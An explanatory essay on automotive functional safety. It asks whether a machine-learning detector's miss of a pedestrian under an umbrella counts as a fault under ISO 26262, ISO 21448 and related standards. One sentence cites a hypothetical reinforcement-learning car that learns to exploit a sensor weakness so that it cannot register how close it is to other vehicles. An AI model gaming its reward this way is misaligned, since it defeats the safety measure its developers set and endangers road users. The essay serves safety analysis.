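# Why perception errors are hard to classify as malfunctions in the safety analysis of machine-learning systems

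## Faults, errors and failures in safety engineering

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a controller that never applies the brakes or a steering motor that turns by itself. Engineers developed its terms to describe parts that break and designs that contain mistakes. Many cars now have perception systems, which use cameras and other sensors to work out what surrounds the vehicle. These systems usually rely on machine learning, in which developers fit the software to examples instead of writing out its rules. A perception system can be wrong about the vehicle's surroundings even when everything in the system works, and safety engineers disagree about how to classify such errors.

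In a hypothetical case, a pedestrian under a large umbrella crosses a city street at dusk in the rain as a car with automatic emergency braking approaches. The car's camera delivers sharp images, but the detector, the program that finds and names objects in them, reports no pedestrian, and the car does not brake. Engineers later find that the camera, wiring, processor, memory and brakes all pass their diagnostics and that the software matches the released version byte for byte.

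### From fault to failure

Engineers usually trace harm done by a computer-based system back through three stages, from failure to error to fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines them starting from the service a system delivers to its users. A failure is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years and becomes active only when some input or condition makes it produce an error.

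Suppose a short circuit in a chip ties one signal line permanently to 0. The short is a fault, but Dubrova's lecture slides, *Design of Fault Tolerant Systems*, use the same example and note that there is no error as long as the line should carry 0 anyway. An error occurs once a calculation needs a 1 on that line, because the chip then holds a wrong value. The error may still have no effect, since a later step can overwrite the value or never use it. If the wrong value reaches the output, for example as a brake command of zero, the chip has failed.

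The software example in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, starts with a programmer who writes a wrong instruction (a fault). Suppose the program runs that instruction only at speeds above 130 km/h. The fault is dormant in town. When the car exceeds that speed on a motorway, the program runs the instruction and stores a braking distance that is too short (an error), and the car brakes too late (a failure).

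The chain repeats from one level to the next, since the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. An engineer designing the brake controller treats the short circuit as a fault, while a semiconductor physicist treats it as a failure caused by something in the material or the manufacturing. This search for causes could go on indefinitely, and Avižienis and colleagues write in the earlier report that "fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion." They add that the stopping point varies with the viewpoint, so a repair shop and a software developer will settle on different causes.

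Deciding that a failure has happened can also take judgement. In the 2004 paper, Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function, which is what people intend it to do, rather than against the written specification of that function. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail if the specification leaves something out or describes it wrongly. They call such an omission or error a specification fault, and note that people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences.

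### Random and systematic faults

Car makers follow *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) known as ISO 26262. It addresses two sources of risk, random hardware failures and systematic failures. The faults behind them call for different remedies.

A random hardware fault is a physical breakdown, such as a cracked solder joint, a worn-out transistor or a memory bit flipped by radiation. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of many chips. The rate is usually written λ and stated per hour of operation. If it is constant, the probability that a part fails within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. A part with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour has about one chance in a thousand of failing within 10,000 hours.

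Redundancy lowers the risk further. If two such parts do the same job and break independently, the chance that both break within those 10,000 hours is the product of the two probabilities, about one in a million. Avižienis and colleagues explain that the two parts can share one design as long as hardware components fail independently. A common arrangement is lockstep, in which two processors run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle. ISO uses lockstep to illustrate the weak point of all redundancy, because the comparison misses a failure if both processors fail in exactly the same way.

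A systematic fault is introduced during specification, design or manufacture and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Software does not wear out, so a failure rate per hour of use describes it poorly. A second copy of a faulty program returns the same wrong answer as the first, but two programs designed differently by separate teams offer some protection. Dionysius Lardner recommended a similar approach in 1834 when writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine. He advised having separate computers (people, at the time) repeat a calculation, preferably by different methods.

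Developers control systematic faults mainly through rigorous development: written requirements, modular design, strongly typed programming languages, reviews, tests, and changes to the process when the same mistake keeps recurring. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) counts 75 such techniques in the software part of the standard's first edition. These techniques reduce the number of faults but don't eliminate them. Around 2001, Avižienis and colleagues estimated that programmers create 10 to 300 faults per thousand lines of code, and that 0.01 to 10 remain after testing and correction. In systems such as transaction processing, they attributed about 60% of failures to design faults and only about 10% to internal physical faults.

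### The definitions in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 defines both functional safety and hazards in terms of malfunctioning behaviour. Functional safety is the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A hazard is a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". Harm means physical injury or damage to health, and the item is the system or group of systems that performs a function at the level of the whole vehicle, such as emergency braking. Malfunctioning behaviour is "failure or unintended behaviour of an item with respect to its design intent".

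The standard also defines the three stages of the chain in its own words. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make an element or an item fail. An error is a mismatch between what a system computes, observes or measures and the value or condition that is true, specified or correct in theory. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has manifested.

These definitions limit ISO 26262 to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. The standard excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls of specification or performance that can create a hazard without any fault. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262 and opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026. The draft vocabulary for that edition keeps the restriction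 to malfunctioning behaviour.

### From a hazard to a safety goal

Before designing the details, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They define the item, list the ways it could misbehave at vehicle level, and combine each hazard with driving situations in which it could hurt someone. ISO 26262 calls each combination a hazardous event. The engineers then rate every hazardous event on three scales.

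| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely situation | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
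| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is how likely the driving situation is to occur, and doesn't include the likelihood that the equipment breaks. Controllability is the chance that the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time. Under ISO's definition, those people can include someone outside the vehicle.

The three ratings give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D, with D the most stringent. If no rating is zero, their sum determines the level. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs no safety measures beyond a normal quality process.

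In the umbrella example, one hazardous event would be a malfunction that keeps emergency braking off while a pedestrian is in the car's path on a city street. An analyst might choose S3, because the impact could kill, and E4, because pedestrians often cross city streets. If the car has an attentive driver, C2 may be defensible, and the total of 9 gives ASIL C. Without a driver, only the pedestrian could still avoid the collision, and the umbrella may well hide the car from view. That points to C3 and ASIL D. Competent analysts could disagree about any of these ratings, and the engineering society SAE International publishes guidance, J2980, to narrow the differences.

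Engineers then write a safety goal for each hazardous event with an ASIL. This is a top-level requirement, such as "the car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its path". The more detailed requirements on sensors, software and brakes inherit the goal's ASIL, which is the same as the event's. A higher ASIL means more work. In the first edition's list of error-handling mechanisms, which Salay and colleagues reproduce, graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced but safe service) is highly recommended from ASIL C upwards, and independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D. Engineers also use methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to look for faults that could violate the goal.

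### Training and testing a detector

Developers train a learned detector on labelled examples rather than writing down what a pedestrian looks like. They collect a large number of road images, and people draw a box around each object and label it as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a car and so on. The detector is usually a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on a labelled image and computes the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the labels. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After many passes through the images, the developers freeze the weights, and the manufacturer installs the detector in its cars.

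On the road, the network processes camera frames, typically many per second. For each frame it produces a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software discards boxes that score below a threshold, say 0.5, and passes the rest to the program that decides whether to brake. Ideally, the scores match how often detections are correct. In an example from Burton (2022), *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, about 80% of all objects detected with a score of 0.8 should be correct detections. Developers have to check this separately, because training does not guarantee it.

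To test a detector, developers run it on labelled images that they kept out of training. They count a box as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the labelled box well enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, and a common minimum is 0.5. A pedestrian without a matching box is a false negative, and a reported pedestrian who is not there is a false positive. With TP for the number of correct detections, and FN and FP for the two kinds of error, the standard summary figures are:

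- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its reported pedestrians that are real

A lower threshold raises recall because it lets low-confidence detections through, but it usually reduces precision. Lower precision matters on the road because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

Missing a pedestrian in one frame seldom does harm, because the next frame arrives a fraction of a second later. Burton therefore considers "detect a pedestrian in the road" too crude as a requirement. Developers need to state from what distance and behind how much obstruction the detector must find a pedestrian, and how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is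 likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next.

Developers expect a network to make some errors on images that were not in its training set. The training images are a small sample of what a car can encounter, and Salay and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the sample is representative. Even a representative sample may contain few safety-critical cases, because these are often rare. Training reduces the average loss, which is barely affected by a very rare combination such as dusk, rain and a large umbrella.

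The test images can have the same gap. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, twelve of them under large umbrellas at dusk. A detector that misses all twelve and finds everyone else still has a recall of 99.88%, which would look excellent. That figure is also only an estimate. Salay and colleagues add that even an exact error rate may differ from the rate a system experiences over a finite stretch of driving.

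Ordinary faults can also make a detector miss people. A flipped bit in the stored weights is a random hardware fault, and a coding mistake in the routine that resizes the images is a systematic one. The umbrella case has neither fault. The weights are the ones that training produced, and the processor multiplies them correctly. If the car has a lockstep pair of processors, both compute the same result from the image, so the circuit that compares their results finds no difference.

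## Why a misclassified object does not fit the definition of a malfunction

In the umbrella case, the detector's output is an error in ISO 26262's sense, because the computed value (no pedestrian) differs from the true one (a pedestrian in the road). Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, note that engineers can check a perception system against ground truth (what is actually there). Engineers have no such reference for software that predicts other drivers' movements or plans the car's own. Nobody disputes that the detector made an error, but people do dispute whether a fault caused it and whether a car that doesn't brake as a result has malfunctioned.

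The argument that the detector has not malfunctioned depends on the word "intended". Behaviour can depart from what the designers intended only if they decided, in enough detail, what the system should do. The designers of a conventional brake controller write this down. The most detailed statement of what a learned detector should do is its set of labelled training images, and in the umbrella case that set contains no image like the one the camera captured.

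### The missing specification

ISO 26262 arranges development in a V shape. On the way down, engineers turn safety goals into system requirements, software requirements, a design and finally code, with each level specifying the one below it. On the way up, they test the code, the assembled software and the whole vehicle against the matching levels. A reviewer can then trace any piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

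Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues wrote in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012) that this chain breaks at object recognition. Engineers understand the physics of a moving car well enough to write complete technical specifications for anti-lock brakes and stability control, but they have no comparable theory of object recognition. Nobody can describe every object that a car may meet, so developers collect labelled examples and rely on the software to generalise. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving cover a very small part of all possible situations, and the correct output for the rest remains unspecified.

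Let X be the set of all images that the camera could deliver, and let g be the function that gives the right answer for each one. A complete specification would define g for every image in X, but a training set gives its value for only N images. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but the street scenes among them still far outnumber the photographs in any collection. A vast number of functions agree with g on the N training images and differ from it elsewhere. Training selects one function, f, that agrees with g on most of those N images.

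Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the risk with a simpler case. They fit a straight line to a few points on a sine wave. The line passes close enough to the points to look satisfactory, but no choice of slope and height will make it follow the wave. Someone who has only the sample points can't tell that the line is the wrong kind of curve.

Checking the software against the training set therefore proves little. Salay and colleagues, who build on this analysis, write that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Spanfelner and colleagues write that testing every neuron of an untrained network would confirm that neurons behave like neurons, but engineers could conclude nothing from it about the safety goals. The umbrella detector would pass such tests, since it computes f exactly, but the value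 of f for this image is "no pedestrian".

Writing the missing specification may be impossible. Salay and colleagues also ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. "An upright person on foot" leaves out someone bending to tie a shoe and someone in a wheelchair. A broader definition would include them but still wouldn't specify which patterns of pixels show a person. They cite psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture such everyday categories and that examples have to supply the rest. Developers can still write partial specifications. If no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, for instance, software can discard taller detections as false positives, but that rule wouldn't help it recognise the person under the umbrella.

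This last step is weaker than the others, at least for the umbrella case. The word "pedestrian" has borderline cases, but anyone standing in that street would agree that a pedestrian was crossing it. Salay and colleagues themselves accept that an abstract, high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete and that engineers can trace it to the hazards. But developers lack a way to refine that requirement step by step into requirements on pixels.

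Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that whether a misclassification counts as a systematic error depends on the level of analysis. It does not count as one at the level of software design, where "any implementation that deals with the example data correctly is basically correct." They do consider it a systematic error with respect to the safety goal, because the developers chose an unsuitable model or too few examples.

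### Two readings of "design intent"

ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as failure *or* unintended behaviour with respect to design intent, and only failure requires a fault. An analyst could therefore accept that the umbrella detector has no fault and still call the missing brake command a malfunction. Whether this argument holds depends on what "design intent" means.

If design intent means the purpose of the function, the car malfunctions whenever it fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path, whatever the cause. The makers of an emergency brake want it to work for people carrying umbrellas. But design intent can also mean the behaviour that the designers specified and accepted. A manufacturer that releases a detector with a recall of 99.88% knows that it will miss some pedestrians. Salay and colleagues say that developers design learned components knowing that the components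 will periodically fail. On this reading, a single miss is consistent with the design intent.

The standard excludes nominal performance, which favours the narrower reading. If every dangerous shortfall from a function's purpose counted as malfunctioning behaviour, the exclusion would cover almost nothing.

Spanfelner and colleagues objected to the exclusion. They pointed to a German court case about an airbag that inflated when the car hit a pothole. Its designers had taken a certain acceleration as the sign of an accident, and the pothole produced the same acceleration. This simplified model of an accident, rather than a mistake in the implementation, caused the airbag to inflate. They argued that if ISO 26262 left out weaknesses of that kind, it would also have to leave out airbags and stability control and would be "largely useless". They wanted the second edition to cover such weaknesses,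 but ISO kept the exclusion and left these weaknesses to ISO 21448.

A numerical requirement helps, but it doesn't settle whether a single misclassification is a malfunction. Suppose the specification demands a recall of at least 99.9%. A detector that scores 99.88% on a suitable test violates it. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) would call that a fault even if no part has broken, since it defines a fault as a system's failure to meet a defined property. But recall describes the detector's performance over many pedestrians. A detector with 99.95% recall meets the requirement and will still miss five people in 10,000, and the person under the umbrella may be one of them.

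### Looking for the fault in the umbrella case

An analyst who thinks a fault caused the miss should be able to say where the fault is. The table lists five possible locations and the possibility that there is no fault.

| Candidate | Requirement violated | Could inspection find it? | Would repair remove the miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None, because no document states what a weight should be | No | Retraining might, but it could create other misses |
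| Missing training images | A data requirement, if one covers this combination | Yes, if someone thinks of umbrellas | Often, but without a guarantee |
| Wrong labels | The labelling instructions | Yes, by checking the labels again | Only if the labels caused it |
| Architecture or training procedure | Usually none | Mainly by comparison with other designs | Possibly, with side effects |
| Written requirement | The safety goal above it | Yes, by review against the driving conditions | Not until the developers also change the detector |
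| No fault, because the image is ambiguous | None | There is nothing to find | No change to the detector alone is sure to |

The weights are the most direct cause, since with other weights the network would have detected the pedestrian. But the stored weights match the released ones, and no single weight has a meaning that a reviewer could check against a requirement. The usual inspection methods don't help much. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the first edition of ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40% do not apply to learned components. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a network. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, reviewers follow a program step by step, but the steps of a network are too opaque for this.

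Whether missing images are a fault depends on the data requirements the developers wrote beforehand. If they required images of pedestrians with umbrellas in every combination of light and weather, a training set without umbrellas at dusk in the rain violates that requirement, and an audit could find the gap. If they required umbrellas, dusk and rain only separately, the same training set may comply. Developers can't require every combination of conditions, because twenty yes-or-no conditions give more than a million combinations. Salay and colleagues suggest measuring how well the data cover the specified conditions, as software testers do with test cases. Spanfelner and colleagues would let developers leave sufficiently rare combinations out of test suites, and umbrellas at dusk in the rain might be one of them.

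Adding the images to the training set may not be enough, because a network can also give wrong results for images it was trained on, as Hu points out in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Training minimises the average loss, and getting every image right is very difficult without overfitting, which means fitting accidental details that don't carry over to new images.

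Wrong labels come closest to an ordinary systematic fault. For example, if labellers had instructions to mark every pedestrian but drew no box when an umbrella hid a person's head and shoulders, the detector would learn to ignore such people. Checking the labels again would reveal the mistake, and the developers could correct it and retrain the detector.

Proving that the labels caused the miss is harder. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce different results even with the same training set. If the retrained detector finds the pedestrian, the cause may be the new labels or this variation between training runs. To find out, the developers would have to train several detectors with each set of labels and compare them.

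The architecture could be at fault if, for example, the network shrinks each image so much that a distant person covers only a few pixels. Better weights could not fix such a network, just as no straight line can fit a sine wave. Salay and colleagues include mistakes in the network's structure and in the learning algorithm among the faults specific to machine learning. But a developer seldom has a requirement that rules out a particular structure, and usually judges the structure by how well the trained network performs.

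The written requirement may itself be wrong. If the detector has to detect a person only when at least half of the body is visible, and the umbrella hides more than half, the detector has met the requirement. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault, and under ISO 21448 it would be an insufficiency of specification. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a similar example, a detection range that is too short for the conditions in which the car will drive. A reviewer could find such a mistake by reading the requirement, but correcting the text does not change how the car behaves until the developers also improve the detector.

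Finally, the image may not contain enough information. In poor light, a person under an umbrella and a folded parasol on a stand could produce nearly the same pixels. If two different scenes give the same image, no function of that image can be right about both. Spanfelner and colleagues describe this problem with a radar that cannot measure height, whose readings for a drinks can or a drain cover may resemble those for a car. A lower detection threshold would catch more people under umbrellas but also make the car brake for more parasols. Another sensor might separate the two, and a slower car would have more time to get a clearer image. Those are decisions about the vehicle as a whole, and the detector may already be as good as its input allows.

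Under these answers, two manufacturers could install identical detectors and only one would have a systematic fault, because only that one had written a requirement for umbrella images. The manufacturer that specified less would have fewer faults to report. An analyst can avoid this by treating the missing requirement as a specification fault. But if every miss is taken as proof of a missing requirement, every perception error is a fault, and the term "fault" no longer distinguishes errors caused by wrong labels from errors caused by an ambiguous image.

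### The case for calling it a systematic fault

Salay and colleagues also make a good argument for the other side. They first set aside faults that only seem specific to machine learning. If a neuron randomly changes its connections while the car is driving, the fault lies in the conventional software that runs the network. Faults in the training set, the network's structure or the learning algorithm have a different origin, but they can only raise the error rate, so that the component gives an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures take that form. Salay and colleagues conclude that the failure analysis of a learned component is no different from that of a programmed one and that the existing recommendations in ISO 26262 apply, though they would add tools for finding mistakes in training data.

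They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A car penalized for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it can't register how close it is. In their view, even this hazard fits the standard, because engineers can trace it to a fault in how the reward was defined.

The ISO 26262 definition of a systematic failure also seems to fit the umbrella case. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the definition as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate. If the camera delivers the same image again, the detector will miss the same pedestrian again, and a new processor won't help. Pai (2025), in *Relating System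 Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, likewise describes the responses of a model that has stopped learning as "systematic in being correct or incorrect", because an identical input always produces an identical response.

An incomplete specification doesn't excuse conventional software either. Engineers who forget to specify what a controller should do on a steep hill have made a mistake, even if the programmers implemented every other requirement perfectly. The airbag that inflated at a pothole followed a handwritten rule, and that rule was still too simple for real driving conditions. On this view, a learned detector has the same problem to an unusual degree, and its developers should still have the duties that come with a fault, even though the method they chose makes the fault hard to locate.

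Many engineers already use "fault" or "malfunction" for perception errors and their effects. Hu, who works at General Motors, lists a network's wrong result in a corner case it wasn't trained on as a fault, alongside missing data, frozen data and late results. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, call it a malfunction when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, perhaps because the image-processing software gave a false positive.

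Yet the argument from failure modes shows only that an analyst can study the effects of a wrong output in the usual way, whatever produced it. It doesn't show that a fault lies behind every wrong output. Salay and colleagues' position is consistent only if these two claims are kept separate, since they also hold that a training set is necessarily incomplete and that a learned component will always have some error rate. Bad training data is a fault when somebody departed from a sound data requirement. The errors that remain after good training are harder to describe as faults.

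Hu's experiments support this. To simulate missing data, Hu replaced values inside a network with zeros. To simulate a corner case, Hu ran an undamaged network, trained on a public image collection, on pictures from a General Motors test vehicle. The missing data showed up as an abnormal lack of variation inside the network. In the corner cases, the sign of trouble was the wrong answer itself, so Hu had to compare the detected objects with a reference, such as known ground truth or the results of another sensor.

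By definition, a systematic failure also has a certain cause that a change can eliminate. In the umbrella case, an analyst can name several contributing causes, but it's doubtful that any change would eliminate the whole class of errors. Spanfelner and colleagues consider some errors of this kind unavoidable "no matter what future developments in sensor technology and computing power we will see." Retraining may fix one miss and introduce another, and changing the threshold trades false negatives for false positives. Developers can make the errors rarer, but that is different from eliminating their cause.

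### What developers must do under each label

Some of the dispute is only about words. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "fault", "error" and "failure" do not have consistent meanings across standards and fields. It uses the software vocabulary of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is the form that the error takes in the software. For Avižienis and colleagues, the fault comes first and leads to the error. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the scattering of signals by airborne particles as an "environmental fault", yet assigns it to ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. It adds that some problems, such as a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age, may fall under either ISO 21448 or the standard for hazards caused by faults, depending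 on the analysis. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, avoids the choice by calling all such errors AI errors, whatever their cause.

ISO 26262 attaches different duties to the labels. For a systematic fault, it prescribes development techniques that grow stricter with the ASIL, and developers must find and correct the fault. It doesn't require them to estimate how often the fault will take effect. Spanfelner and colleagues noted that the standard required failure rates only for random hardware failures.

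Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe a different process for handling a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. Developers identify the hazards and set criteria for acceptable risk. They look for the insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, estimate how likely the resulting hazards are, and compare the risk with the criteria. If the risk is too high, they modify the system. They also test known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones, and they continue searching after the cars are on the road.

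Two teams could therefore handle the same umbrella miss differently. A team that files it as a systematic fault would look for the cause, perhaps decide that the data requirement was incomplete, add images, retrain and close the report once the new detector finds the pedestrian. That label would give the team no reason to check for people carrying large parcels or wearing long capes. A team that files it as a functional insufficiency would treat the umbrella as one example of a triggering condition, look for similar ones and ask how often pedestrians like these cross in front of its cars. If it estimated one dangerous miss per billion hours of driving and its criterion allowed ten, it could release the detector with the known weakness, whereas the team with the open fault report would have no accepted rate to compare the miss with.

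Either classification can lead to bad practice. A company that treats perception errors as malfunctions can close fault reports without learning how often its detector fails, while one that treats them as functional insufficiencies can accept a reassuring risk estimate and leave in place a labelling mistake that would have taken a week to correct. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider the functional insufficiencies of components to fall under both standards, although they find that ISO 26262 covers AI components insufficiently. A developer who applies both standards would correct the labelling mistakes and count the remaining errors.

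Researchers who disagree about the word "malfunction" propose similar remedies. Spanfelner and colleagues wanted to extend ISO 26262 to have developers estimate how often a weak model violates a safety goal, compare the estimate with an accepted rate and monitor violations after release. Salay and colleagues would relax the demand for a complete specification where the function cannot have one. They doubt that better training data alone can make the error rate low enough at a high ASIL, so they call for protection elsewhere in the system. Engineers could add a second pedestrian detector with a different model and different training images, so that a disagreement between the two reveals a possible miss. They could also restrict the learned component to choices already known to be safe. Engineers can use either measure without deciding whether the original miss was a malfunction.

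The classification matters most when a company applies only ISO 26262. If its analysts decide that the umbrella miss is not malfunctioning behaviour, they leave the hazard out of their analysis, and no other process covers it. Spanfelner and colleagues considered ignoring such weaknesses the worst option for developers, because the risks can be as critical as those from hardware failures or implementation mistakes.

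### Definitions that do not depend on a fault

ISO 26262 could have defined hazards more broadly. Salay and colleagues quote a note in the standard that describes its definition of a hazard as "restricted to the scope of ISO 26262" and gives a more general one, "potential source of harm".

Makers of medical devices use the general definition of a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. The 2007 edition of their risk management standard, ISO 14971, is reproduced in full in Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009). It requires manufacturers to document known and foreseeable hazards "in both normal and fault conditions". The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), keeps the general definition.

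Suppose a program that marks suspected tumours on scans misses a tumour while working exactly as its developers built it. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer does not have to decide whether the program malfunctioned before analysing the risk. In the 2007 text, it must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, or list the possible consequences if it cannot estimate the probability. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to make the design inherently safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information such as warnings. If the remaining risk is too high and further reduction is impracticable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit.

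Some methods of analysis are narrower than this broad definition. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* warns manufacturers not to confuse the standard with failure mode and effects analysis, which includes only fault conditions. A manufacturer that relied on that method alone could overlook the missed tumour, even though the standard covers it. ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend its own.

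Civil aviation's definition falls between the two. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for makers of large airplanes, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended", which includes both loss of function and malfunction. An error can be a mistake by the crew or maintenance staff, or a development error such as "a mistake in requirements, design, or implementation". The FAA states that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves.

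Safety assessment in aviation centres on a wider term, the failure condition. This is a condition that affects the airplane or people and to which one or more failures *or errors* contribute. Analysts must also consider bad weather and other adverse circumstances. In 1982, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* already defined mistakes in specification and design as errors, and it described how analysts trace a failure condition back to equipment failures, errors and environmental conditions.

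Pai describes a camera system that warns pilots when their airplane approaches a "No Entry" sign on the ground. Suppose it misses a sign in heavy rain because the developers forgot to include rain in the requirements. That is a development error, so an analyst can count it among the causes of a failure condition even if no part is broken. If there was no development error and the detector simply has a small error rate, the definition fits less well, because a detector that could never recognise that sign in that rain has not stopped working as intended.

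Pai resolves this by treating every incorrect response of the model as a failure. The missed sign appears as a "malfunction" in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes, although Pai assumes that the camera works normally and the data arrive uncorrupted. Pai acknowledges that this departs from convention. Aviation analysts leave errors in conventional software out of fault trees, and the guidelines for airborne software intentionally omit failure probabilities. Pai justifies the approach on the grounds that the model's response to each image is fixed, but images arrive with certain frequencies, so wrong responses do too.

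## How ISO 21448 covers hazards without faults

ISO 21448 grew out of the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, the need to complement a failure-oriented standard emerged during that work, and a working group took up the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards* reports that the SOTIF text was to become Part 14 of ISO 26262, but its scope and complexity delayed the revision so much that the text became a separate document.

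ISO (2019) published ISO/PAS 21448 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of standard. Its introduction explains that a system that senses its surroundings can behave dangerously even when it is "free from the faults addressed in the ISO 26262 series", for example because it can't correctly comprehend a situation. This example explicitly includes functions that use machine learning.

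The specification was mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of SAE International's automation scale, where a driver supervises the car. From level 3 up, the system does the driving, although at level 3 a person must be ready to take over. In June 2022 a full standard (ISO, 2022) replaced the specification, extending the scope to levels 1 to 5, reworking the definitions and adding a clause on monitoring cars after release.

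Neither version is intended for existing systems with well-established design and testing methods, and ISO names airbags as an example. The airbag that inflated at a pothole is therefore outside ISO 21448 as well. ISO (2021) explained in the draft standard that this could change if complex sensing of the road and cabin replaced the accelerometer.

### "Hazardous" instead of "malfunctioning"

ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level". ISO adapted this definition from ISO 26262, replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". An analyst can now list a car's failure to brake for a pedestrian as a source of harm before anyone knows why it might happen. The 2019 specification had no definition of its own, and one of its notes described a hazard as "caused by malfunctioning behaviour",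 which did not suit a document about systems without faults.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out a flaw in the new wording. Neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour". The diagrams in ISO 21448 suggest that it results from a functional insufficiency and may lead to a hazard. This is circular, because a functional insufficiency is itself defined as something that contributes to hazardous behaviour.

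Putze and colleagues would remove the circularity by starting from harm. They would define a hazard as any potential source of harm, following the general definition that medical device makers use, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard.

The circularity matters little in the umbrella case, because everyone agrees that driving at a pedestrian is hazardous. It matters more if the detector finds the pedestrian late and the car stops half a metre away. If analysts don't count that as hazardous behaviour, the late detection doesn't count as a functional insufficiency either. ISO 21448 lets developers decide what counts, since an acceptance criterion may consist of physical parameters that define when a behaviour is hazardous.

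### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 uses its own causal chain instead of ISO 26262's sequence of fault, error and failure. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

The chain starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of the driving scenario that initiates the system's reaction. In the example, ISO identifies this condition as the circumstance that leads to the misidentification. The sign alone is seldom enough to cause the error, because cars with the same system pass thousands of signs without braking. The circumstance might be a bend that places a large sign straight ahead of the car while the sun is low.

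A functional insufficiency is a weakness that, like a dormant fault, is present in the system before a triggering condition activates it. ISO gives low accuracy of perception and misclassification by the algorithm as examples. Analysts call a suspected weakness a potential functional insufficiency until they establish that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

A weakness in one element of the system leads to an output insufficiency. Here the detector reports a vehicle that isn't there, which is a false positive. If the weakness is in the specification of the whole vehicle's behaviour, such as a following distance that is too short, no output insufficiency is involved, because the vehicle then behaves dangerously even if every element produces the output it should.

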